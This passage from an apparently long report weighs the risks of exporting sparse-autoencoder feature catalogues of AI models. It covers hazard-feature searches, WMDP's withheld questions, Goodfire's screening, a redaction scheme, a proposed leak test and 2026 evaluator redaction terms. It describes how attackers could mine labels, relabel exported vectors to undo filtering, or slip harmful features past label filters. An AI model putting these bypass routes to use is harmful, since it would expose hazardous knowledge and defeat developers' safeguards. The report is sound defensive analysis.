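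Such broad features could succeed because the test didn't require narrow ones. For hazardous biology, the general comparison questions came from history, geography, computer science and human aging. For cybersecurity, the team replaced the computer science questions with biology questions. A method that disabled all of the model's knowledge of biology, or all of its knowledge of computing, could have scored very well. The experiment shows that someone can use labels to find a subject area, but not that they can use them to separate the dangerous part from the rest, which an attacker would want from an index.

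The experiment also made the model worse at answering, whereas an attacker would want to make it better. The results give no evidence that turning the same 20 features up would make Gemma better at hazardous biology. The experiment required the ability to read and change activations at every token, so someone with only the labels couldn't try turning the features up.

A search of 12 million features could return much more specific records than a search of 16,000, but it would also return more false ones.

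### Known and unknown concepts

Researchers disagree about what SAEs are good for, and the answer affects how much an attacker could gain. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features help detect a concept the researcher has already specified. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they trained classifiers on public SAEs' features and compared them with several kinds of classifier trained directly on a model's activations.

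With ample training data, a feature classifier looked like the best choice for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it as an option slightly lowered the average result. Features didn't help on average when data was scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some training answers were wrong. They were also often less robust to changes in the text. One feature detected "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 where 0.5 is guessing, but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French.

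These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's biology classifiers, which did better with features on some kinds of prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have used an unusually favourable dataset or too weak a baseline. When they combined features across all the tokens of a text, as Anthropic had, the share of tasks on which features did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% after they gave the ordinary classifiers a better way to combine tokens. They couldn't test the dataset explanation because they didn't have Anthropic's data.

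In one example, a feature separated Italian places from others with a score of 0.989, but its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the labels for Italy would have missed the best feature for it. A hazard feature could likewise have a harmless-sounding label.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept such negative results but argue that they apply to one kind of task, detecting or promoting a known concept, for which many good methods don't use SAEs. SAEs are more valuable when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, because they provide a long list of precise candidates. They concede that results for known concepts have been improving too.

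Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. The labels became hypotheses, such as that headlines with a certain quality get more clicks. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. In another example, researchers found that a model's feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line of verse ending in that word, which showed that it had planned the rhyme.

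An attacker usually starts with a known concept. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon can ask about it directly, so a catalogue gives them no special advantage. An attacker who holds the weights may also have better options than SAE features. Peng and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which prompting and fine-tuning both worked better than SAE features at making a model write about a chosen concept.

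More seriously, a catalogue could suggest something the attacker hadn't thought of, such as an obscure practical problem whose solution makes a weapon easier to build. This fits what Peng and colleagues see as the strength of SAEs, but their examples all include a step that a catalogue reader can't carry out. The headline study used click data to select a few features from the full list. In the rhyme study, researchers could see which features were active at a particular moment. An attacker with a static list of labels has neither kind of information and would have to choose entries by reading them, with no measure of which are useful.

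If the list is short, an attacker might only need to read it. A trained reader could easily get through a few hundred narrow labels about handling pathogens, and one unfamiliar term could lead them to the right literature. This risk combines an attention hazard with an idea hazard, and it is the best argument against exporting very specific labels in bulk. The argument's weakness is that the attacker still has to find out whether the term matters. Unreliable features did little harm in the headline study because the researchers could test each hypothesis against the data, but a weapons hypothesis is far harder to test.

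None of these studies measured uplift, meaning how much better an attacker does with a catalogue than without one. A safe trial could ask participants to extract a harmless secret that a model has learned to withhold, giving all of them chat access and half of them a catalogue as well. Uplift would be the difference between the two groups' success rates. If 20% succeeded with chat alone and 30% with both, the trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. A test with only a handful of experts could easily miss an effect of that size.

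### The questions that WMDP held back

Li and colleagues faced a similar decision about a list of dangerous subjects when they built WMDP. They limited the public questions to less dangerous knowledge and removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information.

The screening relied heavily on human judgment. The team immediately excluded any question that a subject expert flagged as worrying. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those fields. Lawyers then helped assess the whole benchmark against US export controls.

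The team kept the 122 questions as a private test. Two open models got similar scores on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. The public questions are therefore a reasonable stand-in for the more sensitive ones, and withholding those did little to limit most research.

This precedent supports exporting broad labels in a catalogue. Experts who had thought carefully about misuse published the names of whole categories of weapons-related biology, along with detailed questions and answers. A label such as "viruses and disease transmission" reveals much less than that material.

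The precedent is less reassuring about narrow labels, because Li and colleagues also say that some areas of dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) can't be listed publicly. They evidently thought that the name of a subject alone could be hazardous. An automated catalogue might include such a name by accident, because a language model writes the labels without checking whether they should be public.

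WMDP's procedure would also be hard to apply to a whole catalogue. In the earlier illustration, a search for one hazard returned about 11,000 records, most of them false alarms. If two experts each spent a minute on every record, the review would take about 370 person-hours. That is feasible for one important export but not for every researcher's weekly results.

### How Goodfire screened its features

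In September 2024 the interpretability company Goodfire released a chat interface in which users could turn the features of Llama 3 8B up or down. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the company first filtered out a significant portion of the harmful features and sample texts. It also filtered users' messages and the model's replies. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features.

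Later in 2024 the company made features of a much larger model available. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that the company removed about 30% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both figures include dead features, so they don't show how many were harmful. Most of the harmful ones involved graphic descriptions of crime from the public chatbot conversations used to train the SAEs, so the screening was partly a response to what those chatbot users had written.

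Goodfire did not think that releasing SAEs for the leading open models of the time would meaningfully affect biological risks, because the models didn't seem capable enough, though it promised to develop safety evaluations as its work grew. Its reasoning seems sound for those models, but it doesn't show that the risk is low for a much stronger closed model. However, Goodfire's users could use the features, including harmful ones, to change the model's behaviour, while an exported catalogue would only describe them.

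The company closed its demo and API in February 2026. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* has let users search the labels of the larger model's features, but not run new text through the model.

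## What can be removed from a catalogue before export

Goodfire screened its catalogues by deleting whole records. An enclave operator (whoever approves exports) can also remove or blur single fields and release the rest. The invented record below leaks in all four ways. In this example, the model is unreleased, and the researcher built both the dictionary and the catalogue from the developer's training text.

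| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number | 7,204,118 |
| Label | Password flaws in Marlow pump controllers |
| Example passages | Four excerpts from a confidential security audit of a firm called Marlow, one with an engineer's name and phone number; one training example for Juno, an unannounced assistant for water companies |
| Activation density | One token in 5 million of the developer's training text |
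| Vector | 6,144 numbers |

### Redacting the record in six steps

The steps in this table build on each other.

| Step | Mainly reduces | Still leaks | Outsiders can no longer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use public passages and relabel from them | Memorized documents, product behaviour | Hazardous subject, dataset composition | What the feature does on the developer's own text |
| Drop all passages | Personal data in public text | Hazardous subject, dataset composition | Whether the label fits |
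| Give the density as a range | Dataset composition | Hazardous subject, large changes between versions | Small differences in frequency |
| Broaden the label to "industrial equipment" | Signs of dangerous capability | That the model has such a feature | Whether the model has features for specific hazards |
| Delete features active in very few documents | Anything specific to one document | Common subjects | The rarest features |
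| Withhold the vectors | Model size, the subjects of blanked records | Remaining labels and ranges | Near-duplicates, matches with other dictionaries |

Replacing the passages with public ones, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 Sonnet, removes the phone number and the Juno example. It doesn't change the label, which a language model wrote after reading the private passages, so the operator also needs a new label, perhaps "default passwords on industrial equipment".

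If the passages are dropped altogether, readers have to take every label on trust. A score could partly replace the passages. For several Claude features, Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well about 1,000 activations on text from the SAE's training data fitted the proposed meaning. An operator could run the same test on private text inside the enclave and export only the rating. Outsiders would still have to trust the operator, and the rating would cover only text on which the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably a feature activates on all the text that matches its label.

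Replacing exact densities with ranges offers limited protection. If each range spans a factor of ten, a record would show "between one in 10 million and one in a million", but a 26-fold rise after fine-tuning, as in the earlier baking example, would still move a feature into a higher range. Readers could also still compare subjects, because rounding errors largely average out over thousands of records. Measuring densities on public text protects the composition of the training data better, though a change caused by fine-tuning could still show up.

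Density is also a poor way to decide which features are too rare to export. A feature active on one token in 5 million activates 200,000 times in a trillion tokens. Those activations could come from thousands of unrelated web pages, or from a single audit with 200 active tokens that appears in the data 1,000 times. A density cutoff would treat both cases the same, although only the audit is a private document. A better rule would ignore near-copies and delete any feature active in fewer than, say, 50 separate documents. The count should exclude very weak activations, which Templeton and colleagues don't consider especially meaningful. Otherwise, faint activity on unrelated text could bring the audit's feature up to 50 documents.

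The researcher loses little if the vectors are left out of the export but kept in the enclave, where the researcher can look them up by record number on a later visit. Without the vectors, outsiders can't tell whether ten records on one subject are ten concepts or one concept repeated.

After all six steps, the Marlow record would probably be gone, and each surviving record would contain only a number, a vague label and a range. Such a catalogue is safe but of little use for safety research. For many exports, a reasonable compromise would be to take passages, labels and densities from public text, apply the document count, and keep the vectors internal. Readers could still compare each label with real examples. Narrow hazard labels would need a separate decision, because they are the riskiest to publish and also the ones a safety auditor most wants to see.

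### Gaps, wrong labels and later access

Deleting a record leaves a gap in the numbering, so a catalogue without record 7,204,118 skips from 7,204,117 to 7,204,119. A single gap reveals little, because dead features also leave gaps, and most features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary are dead. Keeping the record but blanking its label is worse, because the blank marks the record as sensitive.

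Exporting the catalogue again with a stricter filter creates a bigger problem. Anyone with both files can list the records that disappeared, with their original labels, and this short list shows what the operator now considers dangerous. Renumbering the records randomly would close the gaps in the numbering but wouldn't prevent this comparison, because readers could match the records by label. It is safer to start with a strict filter and relax it later.

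A filter that searches the labels for dangerous terms repeats the labels' errors. With the error rates in the earlier illustration, it would miss 200 of 1,000 hazard features and delete about 10,000 harmless records. Filters have particular trouble with labels that omit a feature's effect on the output. For example, a feature that makes the model write malicious code could have a label that describes only the innocent words that activate it, so the filter would miss it.

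These misses matter little if the catalogue contains only labels, because a reader sees the same harmless description that got past the filter, but they matter more if the export also includes passages or vectors. The operator could then add a filter that ignores labels, by running hazardous text through the model and flagging the features that are unusually active on it, much as Farrell and colleagues did. Deleting every flagged feature would remove a lot of ordinary science, including their feature for natural selection.

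Anyone who has both the vectors and access to the model can write new labels and undo the filtering. The method of Meng and colleagues requires only the vectors and an adapter trained on the model's activations. In their experiments, the labelling model and the model whose features it labelled shared a tokenizer, which made it easy to match activations token by token. Outsiders don't have a closed model's activations, but the operator can't recall an exported file. If the developer releases the weights years later, or someone steals them, anyone with the weights and the old file can label the vectors.

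### A guessing test before export

An operator could measure how much a redacted catalogue still reveals by asking reviewers to guess secrets from it. The design below is a proposal.

The operator makes two copies of the model and trains one on planted material. This could include an invented audit repeated 1,000 times, repair instructions for a fictional machine (a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge), a large batch of text in an uncommon language, and a rule that the model should recommend trains over planes. Both copies also train on the same ordinary text, because narrow training alone leaves unrealistically strong traces. The operator then builds a catalogue for each copy, using the same kind of text as for the real export, and redacts both catalogues in the same way. The catalogue of the copy without the planted material is the control.

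Reviewers don't know which catalogue they have. They answer multiple-choice questions about the planted facts, such as which language is unusually common in the data. If *a* is the share of right answers with the real catalogue and *a*₀ the share with the control, the leak is

G = (a − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

With 40% correct answers against 28% for the control, G is 0.12/0.72, or about 17%. This means the catalogue reveals about a sixth of what reviewers would not have guessed without it.

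A third group should answer without any catalogue, because irrelevant labels can make guesses worse, as they did in Cywiński and colleagues' secret-word test. If a control catalogue misled reviewers in this way, the real one would seem to leak more than it does.

The operator could repeat the test after each redaction step. If dropping the passages cuts G from 17% to 3% and coarsening the densities has no effect, the operator can give the researcher the exact densities again. The reviewers should include AI agents, because they can read millions of records and an attacker could use them too.

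A good result would be reassuring only if the test were large. If reviewers have to write their answers instead of choosing from a list, and they recover none of 30 planted facts, the true recovery rate could still be almost 10%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. With 300 facts and no recoveries, the limit falls to about 1%. Even a large test covers only the kinds of secrets that the operator thought to plant.

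Training two copies of a very large model may also cost more than the export is worth. A cheaper version would use the developer's real secrets, and an unrelated model's catalogue as the control. The reviewers would then need clearance to work in the enclave, since a correct guess would reveal something the developer wants to protect. The comparison would also be less precise, because the two models would differ in many other ways.

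### What outside evaluators may publish

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed terms with outside evaluators who work inside the companies. The terms mostly concern written reports, but they give an idea of how a developer might treat a request to export a catalogue.

In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information. Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute or training, is commercially sensitive. By that reasoning, narrow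 hazard labels would be sensitive for safety reasons, and vectors or densities measured on training data for commercial reasons.

Redactions limited to certain categories can still remove most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

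METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. A catalogue operator would have the same problem, since saying that 200 records about one technique are missing would reveal the technique. The operator could instead state how many records each rule removed, without naming their subjects.

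Of the agreements OpenAI announced in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, the one with Goodfire is closest to a feature catalogue. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire will bring in interpretability researchers to analyse model internals. Their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If so, most of the results may never need an export decision.

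*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment evaluations by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The listed access includes models' written reasoning but not their activations or features. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, which could cover almost every field of a catalogue. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under such a rule, a catalogue of the unreleased model behind Juno couldn't be published even with redactions.

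Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive or work against their developers, has a safeguard against abuse of redactions. According to its statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the pilot. An enclave researcher would need a similar right, because readers of a redacted catalogue could otherwise assume that the model lacks a subject that was deleted from the catalogue.

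OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a section on disclosure periods. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. Delaying a catalogue works well for product secrets, which mostly lose their value when the product goes on sale. It doesn't protect the Marlow audit, which remains just as confidential after the release.

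These terms may change soon. OpenAI told NPR that no standards currently exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Critics in the same article object that the evaluators' access is very narrow.

A developer can also show the full material to a small group in confidence. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the omitted information was commercially sensitive, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity does not rule out confidential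 disclosure, and asked for a copy by 11 December.
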